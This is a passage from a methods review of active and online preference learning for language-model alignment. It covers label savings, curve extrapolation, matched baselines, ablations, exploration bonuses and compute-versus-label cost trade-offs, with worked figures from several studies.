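| Tang and colleagues, offline | fixed dataset | the same dataset |
| Tang and colleagues, online | fixed dataset | current policy |
| Asghari and colleagues, offline | starting model | current policy |
| Asghari and colleagues, periodic | most recently renewed policy | current policy |
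| Asghari and colleagues, online and information-directed | current policy | current policy |

The policy was a Gemma model, and the same judge supplied both the labels and the win rates. The training prompts covered topics such as writing, coding, summarisation, mathematics and science. Tuning used a further 1,000 prompts, and the final evaluation used another 1,000. During label collection, the models sampled each token from the five most probable, which made the responses in a pair differ. During the evaluation, they always chose the most probable token.

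The win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the trained policy's response to the starting model's. The offline condition's one safeguard against over-optimisation was to save the policy every 160 updates and keep the version with the highest win rate on the tuning prompts.

The headline reduction, from more than 200,000 labels to fewer than 20,000, is relative to a baseline that uses labels on the reference policy's responses. It reflects the combined effect of three steps.

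Periodic training differs from offline training mostly in its data source, but this difference begins only at the first renewal, at 25,600 labels. Until then, the judge labels responses from the starting model in both conditions, so comparing them at 20,000 labels cannot show whether adapting the source helps.

A gain from moving from periodic to online training cannot be credited to the fresher data source alone, because the move also brings incremental updates, the affirmative nudge and different training pairs. Offline and periodic training use one random pair per prompt, in both orders. Online training uses the labelled pair and also the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen responses. It then generates responses to a second batch of prompts and trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of those. Online training therefore learns from more pairs per label, and from pairs with more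 contrast.

The final step, from online to information-directed training, comes closest to isolating the effect of active selection, because it mainly replaces the random pair with the one on which the reward estimates disagree most. Asghari and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking whether a comment about water intake is positive or negative. The pair with the most disagreement contains "positive" and "neutral", while the pair with the least contains two ways of writing "positive", so labeling the second pair would provide almost no information about the right answer.

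The paper's text doesn't report a separate label saving for this last step. Readers have to estimate it from the plot of win rate against labels, by choosing a win rate and comparing how many labels online and information-directed training need to reach it. Savings at the same win rate multiply. In an invented example where offline training needs 200,000 labels, online training 50,000 and information-directed training 20,000, the first saving is fourfold and the second two-and-a-half-fold, which makes tenfold in total. The real split could be very different, and it matters to anyone deciding whether to maintain 100 reward estimates or just sample from the current policy.

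### An earlier tenfold saving from a fixed source

Dwaracherla and colleagues reported a saving of the same size in 2024 without updating the language model. For each prompt, their selection rule picked two of 100 candidate responses from Gemini Nano, and they updated a separate reward model on recent data after every 32 labels. The finished system also chose its answer from 100 responses. They averaged win rates over five random seeds and 2,048 test prompts.

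Double Thompson sampling matched the performance that passive exploration reached with 30,000 queries, using about a tenth as many. Gemini Nano wrote the responses in every condition, so this saving comes from selecting which responses to label, not from adapting the generator. The selection still changed the kinds of response being labelled. Double Thompson sampling chose likely winners out of 100 candidates, so its labels covered responses much like those the finished system would return, while passive exploration collected labels on typical responses, most of which the finished system would reject. Some of the saving may therefore come from the same benefit as on-policy sampling, which is having labels on the responses the system will actually produce.

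The two DeepMind studies also differ on which selection rule works. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested a rule called infomax, which is much the same as the information-directed rule in the 2026 study. Infomax did well in the early rounds but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. They suspect that it kept collecting information about responses already known to be poor. An adapting policy might reduce this problem by producing fewer poor responses as it improves, but neither study tests that explanation.

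### Reading an efficiency ratio from two curves

To project the saving beyond their data, Asghari and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the offline and information-directed results:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}.$$

Here $w(n)$ is the win rate after $n$ labels. The constant $a$ is the number of labels at which the fitted win rate is 50%, meaning no better than the starting model. The constant $b$ sets how quickly the loss rate, $1-w$, falls with more labels. Each doubling of the labels multiplies the loss rate by $2^{-b}$, so with $b = 0.1$ it removes about 7% of the remaining losses.

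An efficiency ratio compares the labels that two methods need for the same win rate. Setting the two fitted curves equal gives

$$n_{\text{off}} = a_{\text{off}}\left(\frac{n_{\text{act}}}{a_{\text{act}}}\right)^{b_{\text{act}}/b_{\text{off}}}, \qquad \frac{n_{\text{off}}}{n_{\text{act}}} \propto n_{\text{act}}^{\,b_{\text{act}}/b_{\text{off}} - 1}.$$

If both methods have the same $b$, the ratio is constant. If the active method has a larger $b$, the ratio grows without limit, regardless of how real models behave at large label counts.

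A large ratio can correspond to a modest difference in win rate. Suppose offline training has $b = 0.1$ and reaches a win rate of 62% with 20,000 labels. The formula then gives about 70% with 200,000. A method that reaches 70% with 20,000 labels is ten times as efficient, but its win rate is only eight points higher with the same number of labels. The ratio is also sensitive to small errors because the curve is so flat. Offline training would need 40% more labels to reach 71% instead of 70%, so a one-point error in the active method's measured win rate changes the ratio by about 40%.

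### Why the thousandfold saving is a projection

The measured saving is a little more than tenfold, at just under 20,000 labels. The thousandfold figure comes from extrapolating the fitted curves to a million labels for information-directed training and a billion for offline training. The training pool held 200,000 prompts with one label each, so these label counts are five times and 5,000 times the number it could supply.

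The two headline figures imply how much steeper the active curve must be. Between them, the active label count rises from 20,000 to a million, which is fiftyfold, while the matching offline count rises from 200,000 to a billion, which is 5,000-fold. The ratio of the exponents is therefore about

$$\frac{b_{\text{act}}}{b_{\text{off}}} \approx \frac{\log 5000}{\log 50} \approx 2.2.$$

The projection is sensitive to the ratio of exponents. Even if the measured tenfold saving is exactly right, a ratio a tenth lower would reduce the projected saving at a million labels from 1,000-fold to about 430-fold, and a ratio a tenth higher would raise it to about 2,300-fold.

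The formula also assumes that both methods keep improving towards a win rate of 100%. The win rate is an average preference probability, so even 99% would require a reward gap of about 4.6 on a typical prompt. A nine-billion-parameter model may be unable to write responses that much better than those it wrote before training. All the performance curves in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments seemed to level off, which they attributed to the limited capacity of the reward model. If offline training levels off below the active method, it can't match the active method with any number of labels, and the ratio has no finite value. If both level off at the same win rate, the active method reaches it with fewer labels but doesn't produce a better model.

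Researchers could do a partial check with the existing runs by fitting both curves to the results from the first 50,000 labels and seeing how well they predict the win rates at larger counts. If the predictions were good, that would support extending the curves somewhat further, but not by a factor of 5,000.

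## Which baselines and ablations does a given claim need?

The most important baseline for a claim about one component is the same method without that component. Suppose a method generates sixteen responses to each prompt, scores every pair by uncertainty, and trains on the highest-scoring pair with a modified DPO loss. If the claim is about the score, the baseline should keep the sixteen responses and the modified loss but pick the pair at random. Standard DPO would be the wrong baseline for this claim because any improvement over it could come from the modified loss.

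### The comparator for each claim

| Claim | Decisive comparator | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A score picks better pairs | random pair from the same pool, on the same prompts | whether a cheaper score would do as well |
| A score picks better prompts | random prompts from the same eligible set, with the same rule for pairs | whether the chosen prompts are simply harder |
| A new source of responses helps | on-policy and hybrid sampling, as well as reference-policy sampling | whether the source also suits other losses |
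| An exploration bonus helps | same algorithm with the bonus weight at zero | whether the bonus acts through the data or the loss |
| Uncertainty estimates help | selection by the point estimate alone | whether the uncertainty estimates are accurate |
| Collecting labels during training helps | offline training with the same judge and label budget | which part of online training helps |
| Training improves the model at all | untrained starting model | which ingredient of the method helps |

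Something has to write the responses, so an ablation can replace their source but not remove it, and the measured gain depends on the replacement. A new sampler needs to be tested against all three comparators, because the strongest one differed between Shi and colleagues' two prompt sets.

A claim that uncertainty estimates improve response selection needs a control that uses only the point estimate, the model's single best guess at a response's reward. A selector with twenty output networks may beat random selection because the average of their predictions is accurate, even if their disagreement adds nothing. The control keeps all twenty networks but ranks responses by their average prediction. For DeltaUCB, the control pairs the responses with the highest and lowest average predictions.

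*Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) gives a good example of a matched control. In its method, a learned component decides which examples in an offline dataset get new responses from the current policy. The ablation keeps the training procedure but generates new responses for a random half of the examples, or for all of them. Using all of them produced more data but worse results than the learned choice, so the amount of data can't explain the gain.

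### Cheap rules, untrained models and offline training

A win over random selection is less impressive if a simple rule does as well. The obvious rule to test is best against worst of N, which scores N responses and trains on the highest and lowest. Melikidze and colleagues included it under the name MaxMin. Xie and colleagues compared XPO with a public model trained on the best and worst of eight responses. The public model had a higher length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (31.7% against 29.4%), but XPO scored higher on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark (27.2% against 23.1%). The public model's training used four times as many generated responses as XPO's.

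The number of labels this rule needs depends on the judge. A reward model can score all eight responses directly, but a person who only compares pairs needs ten comparisons to be sure of finding the best and worst, even if their judgements are perfectly consistent. When labels are limited, a fair version of the rule ranks the responses by the learned reward and sends only the highest- and lowest-ranked to the judge.

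The untrained starting model belongs in every results table, mainly because it shows whether training made the model worse. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, XPO finished at 76.0% and iterative DPO at 72.9%. The starting model scored 73.5%, so XPO gained 2.5 points and DPO lost about half a point. After one round, DPO had scored 77.8% and XPO 76.6%, so XPO's final lead reflects a later drop in DPO's score.

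A claim that collecting labels during training is worth the extra effort needs an offline baseline. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) used the same judge to supply preferences for online and offline training. A 70-billion-parameter model reached a win rate of 85.5% on AlpacaEval prompts after online training and 81.0% after offline training. Online training could query the judge about each new response, so the comparison doesn't hold the number of labels equal. An offline baseline also can't show that a selection score or a bonus helps, because the source of the responses changes too.

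### Exploration bonuses as a worked case

Setting a bonus weight to zero removes the bonus and changes nothing else, so the right baseline is unusually easy to build. Three papers add bonuses to iterative DPO and train for three rounds with labels from a judge model.

Xie and colleagues tested XPO this way in 2024. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) introduced GEB, a family of bonuses designed to favour responses that the reference policy rarely generates. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposed DEPO, whose bonus accounts for how different a pair is from earlier ones. The arrows in the table run from the result without the bonus to the result with it, and the ranges cover three versions of GEB.

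| | XPO | GEB | DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | fine-tuned Llama-3-8B; Mistral-Instruct | fine-tuned Llama-3-8B |
| Bonus-free condition | iterative DPO | f-DPO, equal to DPO under the KL penalty | iterative DPO |
| Same sampler, data and number of rounds | yes | yes | yes, as described |
| Win rate on held-out prompts | not reported | Llama: 73.1% → 74.3–75.0%; Mistral: 78.4% → 79.7–81.0% | 72.5% → 74.1% |
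| AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | 27.3% → 29.4% | Llama: 25.7% → 24.9–28.3% | 36.1% → 41.6% |
| Other benchmarks | Arena-Hard: 24.9% → 27.2% | MATH-500, Llama: 67.6% → 68.4–71.0% | GSM8K: 77.4% → 78.4% |

The XPO experiment does not quite test the algorithm in the XPO proof, which relies on hybrid sampling. Xie and colleagues drew both responses from the current policy with $\beta$ at 0.1, although they warn that sampling this way can prevent exploration when $\beta$ is small. They also halved the bonus weight in the second round and set it to zero in the third. The runs with and without the bonus therefore used the same loss in the last round, so any effect of the bonus had to come from earlier rounds. They caution that changing the random seed can move the chat results by three or four points, which is more than XPO gained on either chat benchmark.

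Li and colleagues show that one common theoretical form of the bonus does nothing under the KL penalty. That bonus encourages reward estimates under which the best policy would score highly. Expressed through the policy instead of the reward, it becomes

$$\beta \log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \log \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = \beta \log 1 = 0.$$

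Practical methods have an effect only because they change or approximate this form. Li and colleagues include the null bonus as a baseline, and under the KL penalty its results match the bonus-free condition's to every digit. Training it separately with a new seed would have been more useful, because any difference between two runs of the same algorithm is an estimate of noise.

The GEB experiments also included three earlier bonuses, none of which improved win rate with both starting models. Compared with no bonus, XPO lost 0.7 points of win rate with Llama and gained 1.3 with Mistral, VPO lost 1.5 and gained 0.2, and SELM gained 1.1 and lost 0.9. The average effect of the three was close to zero. Every version of GEB improved win rate with both models, although the reported results use the best of five bonus weights.

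GEB made a bigger difference on hard mathematics problems. Li and colleagues removed about 5,000 training problems that the reference model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts, which left 12,000. After training on these, the GEB policies solved an average of 62% to 63% of test problems across three benchmarks within sixteen attempts, compared with 57% for DPO. This fits the theory that a bonus helps most when good responses are rare. But counting success within sixteen attempts favours varied answers, so a policy could improve on this measure without doing better on a single attempt. Repeating the comparison on the 5,000 easier problems would test whether rarity explains the gain.

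### Doubts about the DEPO baseline

The source of the baseline results for DEPO is less certain. Zhang and colleagues compare DEPO with DPO, XPO and POPO, a method from *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025). Their win rates for these three methods match that paper's after rounding in the first and second rounds, and are very close in the third. They do not state whether they reran the methods. If they reused the results, DEPO and its baselines were run separately.

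The sweep of DEPO's bonus weight has no run at zero. As the weight shrinks, the results should approach DPO's, but at the smallest weight, a tenth of the default, the average reward on held-out prompts was -3.89, well below DPO's -2.36. Either the runs are very noisy or the two conditions differ in something besides the bonus, unless a small bonus does harm that a larger one undoes.

A further control would isolate what is new in DEPO. In the practical loss, the bonus for a response $y'$ is

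$$\alpha\, \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} + b\right),$$

where $b$ is larger for pairs that differ more from earlier ones. Because $b$ doesn't depend on the policy in training, it can affect an update only by changing the slope of the sigmoid. At the default scale, $b$ is typically about 0.02, which changes the slope by at most about 2%. The decisive comparator for the claim that past data should guide the bonus is therefore DEPO with $b = 0$. Zhang and colleagues tested three scales for $b$, but not zero.

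Published figures can't replace a matched baseline. Starting from similar fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, iterative DPO scored 27.3% on AlpacaEval 2 in Xie and colleagues' experiments, 25.7% in Li and colleagues', and 36.1% in the POPO and DEPO papers. The studies used different judges, so differences in training could explain this spread, but scores also varied for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a public model that none of them trained. It scored 32.6% in the XPO evaluation and 22.9% in the POPO evaluation, and this 9.7-point difference is larger than any gain in the table.

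### Does a bonus improve the data?

An exploration bonus should lead to more useful comparisons, but it also changes the loss directly. A baseline with the bonus weight set to zero shows only the combined effect. The first round helps separate the two, because the starting model writes all of that round's responses with or without the bonus. If the run with the bonus is ahead after one round, the difference must therefore come from the loss or from chance.

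On AlpacaEval prompts scored by the training judge, DEPO led DPO by 2.1 points after one round and by 1.6 after three. The lead after one round can't be due to better exploration. On held-out prompts similar to the training prompts, the lead grew from 0.2 to 1.6 points, which is what better exploration would produce. The comparison is imperfect because gaining a point is harder when the win rate is already above 90%.

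The altered loss may make responses longer. According to *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, the bonuses in XPO and POPO encourage length, and both methods produced responses about 4% longer than DPO's. Win rates that don't adjust for length could partly reflect the extra length.

A direct test would be to save the pairs from both conditions and train a fresh copy of the starting model on each set with plain DPO. If the pairs from the bonus condition produce the better policy, the bonus improved the data. The pairs should stay in their original order, since Tang and colleagues found that shuffling online data can remove much of its benefit.

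### Ablations and what their results would mean

| Ablation | If the gain stays the same | If the gain changes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the selection scores | something other than the scores causes it | a gain that disappears depended on the scores |
| Vary the pool size | choosing among more responses adds little | growth suggests a useful score; a fall in large pools suggests that the selector exploits errors |
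| Change the source of the second response | the method works with more than one sampler | the ingredient depends on how responses are paired |
| Refresh the sampler less often | slightly old responses are good enough | a smaller gain means that fresh responses matter |
| Sweep the label budget | the advantage holds at every budget tested | a gain that shrinks with more labels reflects faster learning, not a better final model |
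| Add label noise | the method tolerates an imperfect judge | a smaller gain means that it relied on consistent labels |
| Change the policy's size | the result is more likely to hold for other sizes | a gain that shrinks with size may not matter for large models |

Shuffling randomly reassigns scores to pairs but keeps the pool, the computation and the set of scores the same. If the selector picks one pair per prompt, shuffling within the prompt is equivalent to random selection, so the two should perform alike. A clear difference would point to a mistake in the code. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) uses a similar control, replacing a feature predicted from the prompt with one generated independently of it.

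When a selector ranks all pairs from many prompts together, two shuffled controls can separate the benefit of choosing prompts from the benefit of choosing pairs within each prompt. Shuffling scores only within each prompt preserves the choice of prompts but makes the choice of pairs random, while shuffling scores across all prompts makes both choices random. The difference in performance between the two controls measures the benefit of choosing prompts, and the difference between the real scores and the within-prompt shuffle measures the benefit of choosing pairs.

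Testing with two responses per prompt is another useful check, because there is only one possible pair and a score for choosing pairs should have no effect. Any remaining gain must have another cause, such as the choice of prompts. At the other extreme, *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) argues that large pools amplify a judge's errors and shift the training data towards harder problems. Suppose the policy can't solve a problem and an automatic checker accepts 2% of wrong answers. The chance of accepting at least one wrong answer, which training would then treat as the winner, is 4% with two attempts, 28% with sixteen and 73% with 64.

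How much we learn from a preference label depends on where the second response comes from. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* explains that when one response is much better than the other, a small error in the predicted preference can correspond to a large error in reward. An error of one percentage point in the predicted preference corresponds to a reward error of about 0.04 when the responses are tied, but about 1.5 when their rewards differ by five. This supports Li and Yan's argument for comparing good responses with each other.

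Refreshing the sampler matters especially for a bonus, because the bonus can change the data only when a newly trained policy starts generating. In a three-round experiment, this happens only twice. Running more, smaller rounds with the same total number of labels would show whether having so few refreshes limited the gains.

We can also roughly estimate label savings from the results after each round. If we interpolate linearly between XPO's second- and third-round scores on AlpacaEval 2, XPO would match DPO's final score after about 2.6 rounds, a saving of about 14%. The same calculation for DEPO on held-out prompts gives about 10%. Both are far below the tenfold savings in the DeepMind studies. A proper sweep would train each condition separately at several budgets.

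An ablation of label noise should include both randomly flipped labels and labels drawn from Bradley-Terry probabilities, because a selector that tends to pick near-ties may work with random flips but fail with Bradley-Terry labels.

A larger policy usually also starts with better responses. If an ingredient helps less as the policy grows, researchers can test whether size or starting quality is responsible by comparing small and large policies on prompts where their initial average rewards are similar.

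### Testing two changes together

Most ablation studies start from the full method and remove one ingredient at a time. This can be misleading when two ingredients do the same job or work only in combination. A two-by-two design instead trains all four combinations, for example the old and new samplers each with the old and new losses. The win rates in this table are invented.

| Case | Neither | New loss only | New sampler only | Both | Interaction |
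|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add up | 60% | 63% | 63% | 66% | 0 |
| Either is enough | 60% | 66% | 66% | 66% | -6 |
| Only the combination works | 60% | 60% | 60% | 66% | +6 |

The interaction is the gain from the new loss with the new sampler, minus its gain with the old sampler:

$$(\text{both} - \text{new sampler only}) - (\text{new loss only} - \text{neither}).$$

If either the sampler or the loss is enough to produce the full gain, removing just one from the full method doesn't lower the score. Removing them one at a time would therefore make both look useless, even though removing both lowers the score by six points. This could happen if each led the policy to the same rare, good responses. If the gain requires both, removing either one lowers the score by six points, and readers might add the two drops and credit the method with a gain of twelve points instead of six.

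*AutoPref* (2026) uses this design to compare models trained on preferences between solutions to route-planning and scheduling problems. It tests an existing loss and a new one, each with uniform weights and with new weights for the training pairs. On both kinds of problem, each new component alone lowered the objective value, and the two together lowered it most.

Measuring an interaction as precisely as a simple difference takes twice as many runs per condition, because the interaction combines the noise of four conditions instead of two. But the extra conditions also help measure the average effect of each ingredient, since all four contribute to it.

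Exploration bonuses are a good candidate for this design because Li and Yan's proofs show that a bonus can succeed or fail depending on how responses are paired. The four conditions would combine a zero or positive bonus weight with on-policy or hybrid sampling. Published results nearly cover these conditions. The POPO paper reports final win rates for plain DPO of 91.2% with on-policy sampling and 89.4% with hybrid sampling. Zhang and colleagues report 92.5% and 91.7%, respectively, with the DEPO bonus.

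Taken at face value, the bonus adds 1.3 points with on-policy sampling and 2.3 with hybrid sampling, an interaction of one point. But the four figures come from two papers, and Zhang and colleagues report 92.8%, not 92.5%, for DEPO in their main results, with what they describe as the same default sampler. Confirming an interaction this small would require repeated runs of all four conditions in one experiment.

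## What has to be held equal between the conditions?

An experiment is fair only if both conditions have comparable resources, which researchers usually take to mean the same number of labels. In *The Speed-up Factor*, Kath, Gouvêa and Sonntag (2026) found 306 papers published from 2017 to 2024, mostly at major AI conferences, that tested a rule for choosing what to label. Of these, 271 plotted performance against the number of labels, but only 57 reported how long the rule took to run. Most of these papers would therefore not show whether a method saved labels by using far more computation.

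### Six budgets that cannot all match

An online experiment uses preference labels, judge calls, prompts, generated responses, gradient updates and time. The table gives estimates of these for the two conditions behind the tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues report. The estimates are based on their description of the algorithms and assume that offline policy training uses batches of 64 prompts, as label collection does.

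| Budget | Offline | Information-directed |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Extra judge comparisons, to choose the final version | about 20,000 | none described |
| Prompts used in training | 200,000 | up to 40,000 |
| Generated responses | 800,000 | 640,000 |
| Policy updates | 3,125 | 625 |
| Wall-clock time | not reported | not reported |

The information-directed condition uses a tenth as many labels as the offline condition but generates only a fifth fewer responses. For each label, it generates sixteen responses to the labelled prompt and sixteen to another prompt that it never sends to the judge. The offline condition generates four responses per label, two for the judge and two during policy training.

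Some of these budgets depend on each other. If a method generates $M$ responses to each prompt and labels one pair of them, then $L$ labels require $ML$ responses. A condition with sixteen responses per prompt and a condition with two can therefore use the same number of labels or the same number of responses, but not both.

Making the random condition generate fourteen responses that it never uses would equalise the budgets only on paper, because extra responses do not improve a random baseline. Oh and colleagues describe their generation budgets as matched, yet their appendix lists generating a candidate pool as an additional overhead of active selection. A count of the responses generated in each condition would show whether the budgets matched.

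The number of gradient updates is also hard to hold equal when the conditions have different numbers of labels. Suppose one condition has 10,000 labels and the other 5,000. If both make the same number of updates, the condition with 5,000 labels trains on each label twice as often, which risks overfitting, but if both use each label equally often, it makes half as many updates and may stop too early.

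Matching computation exactly can also handicap a baseline. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses simulated control tasks to test a method that needs only one update after each new query. Most of its rivals have to retrain on all the earlier queries. When the researchers cut the rivals' training to match their method's computation, three of them failed to converge. The result is useful to someone with very little computing power, but it doesn't show which method learns most from each label.

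Wall-clock time depends on the hardware, the code and the judge. An online run that collects 10,000 labels in batches of 64 needs 157 batches. If human annotators take an hour per batch, labelling alone takes six and a half days. An offline run could send out all 10,000 pairs at once.

### Choosing which budget to fix

The claim determines which budgets need to match.

| Claim | Hold equal | Let differ, but report |
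|---|---|---|
| The method needs fewer labels | all labels, including any used before selection begins | generated responses and computation |
| The score picks better pairs | labels, prompts, pool size and updates | time spent on selection |
| The method works with few prompts | prompts available and labels | generated responses |
| The sampler speeds up optimisation | updates and information from the judge | time per update |
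| The method is cheaper overall | total cost, at a stated price per label | labels and generated responses |
| The method finishes sooner | hardware and wall-clock time | labels and computation |

For a claim about labels, researchers can either fix the number of labels and compare quality, or fix the quality and compare the number of labels needed.

The best pool size also depends on which resource is scarce. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained reward models on pairs that contained the best of $N$ responses. With 16 responses per prompt, 2,048 pairs gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with two responses per prompt. The larger pool needed a quarter as many pairs but twice as many generated responses (32,768 instead of 16,384).

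Pukdee and colleagues describe a trade-off in pool size. A larger pool widens the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses, which makes each pair easier to learn from, but it also narrows the range of comparisons in the data. On synthetic data, pools of two matched or beat larger pools once there were at least 8,192 pairs. On real prompts, small pools caught up with larger ones but did not beat them. They recommend large pools when labels are scarce and small ones when generation is the bottleneck. They measured only the reward model's accuracy, so the best pool size for training a policy could be different.

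### Labels and prompts that go uncounted

A method's reported label count can leave out many of the judge calls it used. MaxMin, which pairs the best of thirty responses with the worst, stores one pair per prompt, as random selection does. Melikidze and colleagues had their judge score each response separately for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following, so MaxMin needs 120 judge calls per stored pair and random selection needs eight. Plotting results against the number of stored pairs would hide this difference.

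The same problem affects the saving that Pukdee and colleagues found. A person might pick the best of sixteen images at a glance, but an annotator who can only compare pairs has to run a knockout tournament. With sixteen responses, that takes fifteen comparisons, because every response except the winner has to lose at least once. Pukdee and colleagues count $\log_2 N$ comparisons, or four, which is actually the number of rounds. The 2,048 pairs would then take 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 pairs from pools of two. The larger pool would therefore need more labels as well as more generated responses.

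The baseline can also use judge calls that go uncounted. The offline condition in Asghari and colleagues chooses its final policy by judging about twenty saved versions on 1,000 tuning prompts each. That takes about 20,000 comparisons, as many as there are labels in the whole information-directed run. If the judge were a person, these comparisons would count toward the label budget.

A selector that chooses prompts scores more prompts than it sends for labelling. Suppose it generates sixteen responses to each of 640 prompts and keeps the 64 prompts with the most varied responses. It generates 10,240 responses to obtain 64 labels, while random selection needs only 128, two per prompt. The selector also draws on ten times as many prompts, which hardly matters when prompts are free but does when specialists have to write them. Both conditions should draw from the same pool, and the paper should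 report how many prompts were scored and how many were labelled.

The opposite can happen when a selector returns to the same prompts. If the pool holds 10,000 prompts and the budget is 10,000 labels, random selection without replacement labels every prompt once. A selector that keeps choosing prompts with varied responses might label only a few thousand different prompts, some of them several times. Its training data would then cover fewer topics, even though it had scored more prompts.

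Many active methods also need labels on some randomly chosen examples before their scores are informative. Papers sometimes leave these warm-up labels out of the total. The speed-up factor that Kath and colleagues propose counts only labels added after the start. Suppose both conditions begin with the same 1,000 labels, and active selection then needs 1,000 more to reach the quality that random selection reaches with 4,000 more. The speed-up factor is 1,000/4,000, or 0.25. If the first 1,000 are included, active selection needs 2,000 labels and random selection needs 5,000, a ratio of 0.4.

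Warm-up labels can also come from another project. Melikidze and colleagues don't count the labels used to train Skywork-Reward-V2, the ready-made reward model their selectors are built on. A developer who can download the same model may reasonably leave those labels out too, but a developer in a field without a good reward model would have to collect them. Running the selector on an untrained backbone as well would show how much of the reduction in labeling depends on the reward model's training labels.

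### When saving labels saves money

Suppose random selection needs 10,000 labels and 20,000 generated responses to reach a certain quality. Active selection reaches the same quality with 5,000 labels and 80,000 responses. It saves 5,000 labels but generates 60,000 more responses, so it is cheaper only if one label costs more than

$$\frac{80{,}000 - 20{,}000}{10{,}000 - 5{,}000} = 12 \text{ generations}.$$

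More generally, let $g_a$ and $g_r$ be the number of responses that active and random selection generate per label, and suppose random selection needs $s$ times as many labels. The break-even price of a label, measured in generations, is

$$\frac{g_a - s\,g_r}{s - 1}.$$

In the example, $g_a = 16$, $g_r = 2$ and $s = 2$. If random selection needed 1.5 times as many labels as active selection, the break-even price would rise to 26 generations. If it needed four times as many, the price would fall to 2.7. At eight times as many, both methods generate the same number of responses, so active selection is cheaper at any label price. These figures leave out the compute used to calculate the selection scores.

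Human labels easily pass the test in this example. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers about 30 cents per comparison in 2023, so active selection would be cheaper if a generation cost less than 2.5 cents. Melikidze and colleagues used about 600 GPU-hours to generate 1.8 million responses, or 1.2 GPU-seconds per response. At an assumed price of \$4 per GPU-hour, twelve generations cost about 1.6 cents. Random selection would become the better choice only if human labels cost less than about one-nineteenth of their 2023 price.

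Dubois and colleagues' simulated judge cost 0.6 cents per comparison, below the 1.6 cents needed. Label and computing prices change quickly, so developers should repeat the calculation with their own prices.

When the judge runs on the developer's own machines, the comparison can be made in GPU time alone. Melikidze and colleagues estimate that scoring the whole pool took another 600 GPU-hours, so scoring a response took about as long as generating one. Labeling a pair therefore took about as much GPU time as two generations, far below the break-even point of twelve. With this judge, random selection in the example would use as much GPU time as 40,000 generations, and active selection as much as 90,000.

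A slower judge can reverse the result. Letting the judge reason before giving its scores made it about fifteen times slower, so each label would take about as long as 30 generations. Random selection would then take as long as 320,000 generations and active selection as long as 230,000. However, the reasoning also made the judge agree less often with the dataset's existing preferences, so the extra time would have been wasted here.

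The same approach gives a rough estimate of the compute needed for each stored pair under the rules that Melikidze and colleagues tested. It assumes that every response took the same compute, although the responses came from models of very different sizes. UltraFeedback's rule scores four random responses and pairs the best with one of the others.

| Rule | Responses needed | Responses scored | Cost per pair, in generations |
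|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Random | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| UltraFeedback's rule | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| DRTS | 30 | 2 | 34, including selection |
| MaxMin | 30 | 30 | 60 |

With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 DRTS pairs beat 60,000 random pairs. The DRTS pairs took the equivalent of 170,000 to 340,000 generations, compared with 240,000 for the random pairs. DRTS therefore used six to twelve times fewer labels but roughly as much computation, assuming a judge that takes little compute. With human labels, the saving would be large.

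DRTS might not need all thirty models. With the five largest and five smallest, it gained 0.090 on the policy benchmarks, compared with 0.112 for the full pool. With only the fifteen largest, the gain fell to 0.017. A wide range of quality in the pool seems to matter more than the number of models, so some of the generation compute is probably avoidable.

Papers on active selection often justify its computation by the high price of human labels. Lin and colleagues do this for their gradient-based selector, as does *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), which extends a similar method to several objectives. The argument works only if the method saves enough labels. Lin and colleagues generate 3,000 responses for every 50 labels, or 60 per label. If random selection needed twice as many labels, the break-even price of a label would equal the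 cost of 56 generations, or about 7 cents at the costs assumed above. If it needed only 1.2 times as many, the break-even price would equal the cost of 288 generations, or about 38 cents, which is more than the crowdworkers charged.

A large relative overhead can also cost little money. The twentyfold overhead that Oh and colleagues measured is an extra 172 seconds on one GPU per cycle. If each cycle collects 64 labels, as their batch size suggests, this adds 2.7 seconds of GPU time per label, or about 0.3 cents. That would be easy to justify if the method halved the number of human labels.

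### Settings that both conditions should share

Several settings have no budget attached but can still produce a difference between conditions.

- The starting checkpoint should be the same for the policy and for any reward model. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on preferred responses from the dataset, then started both selectors from the result. Asghari and colleagues also started all their reward models from the same network and kept them close in size.
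- Prompts should arrive in the same order. If a method chooses its own prompts, both conditions should receive the same pools in the same sequence.
- The decoding temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, should match during label collection. A higher temperature makes the pool more varied and gives a selector more to choose from. Evaluation can use a different temperature, provided that both conditions use it.
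- The length limit should match because many judges favour longer responses, and a low limit can cut off good answers.
- The judge should be the same version, with the same instructions and scoring method. Melikidze and colleagues asked one model for scores in four ways. Its agreement with existing preferences ranged from 73% to 77%, and the share of ties from zero to 15%. If a company can update the judge without notice, researchers should run the conditions side by side.
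- The regularisation anchor and its weight $\beta$ should match. If the anchor moves during training, it should follow the same rule in both conditions.

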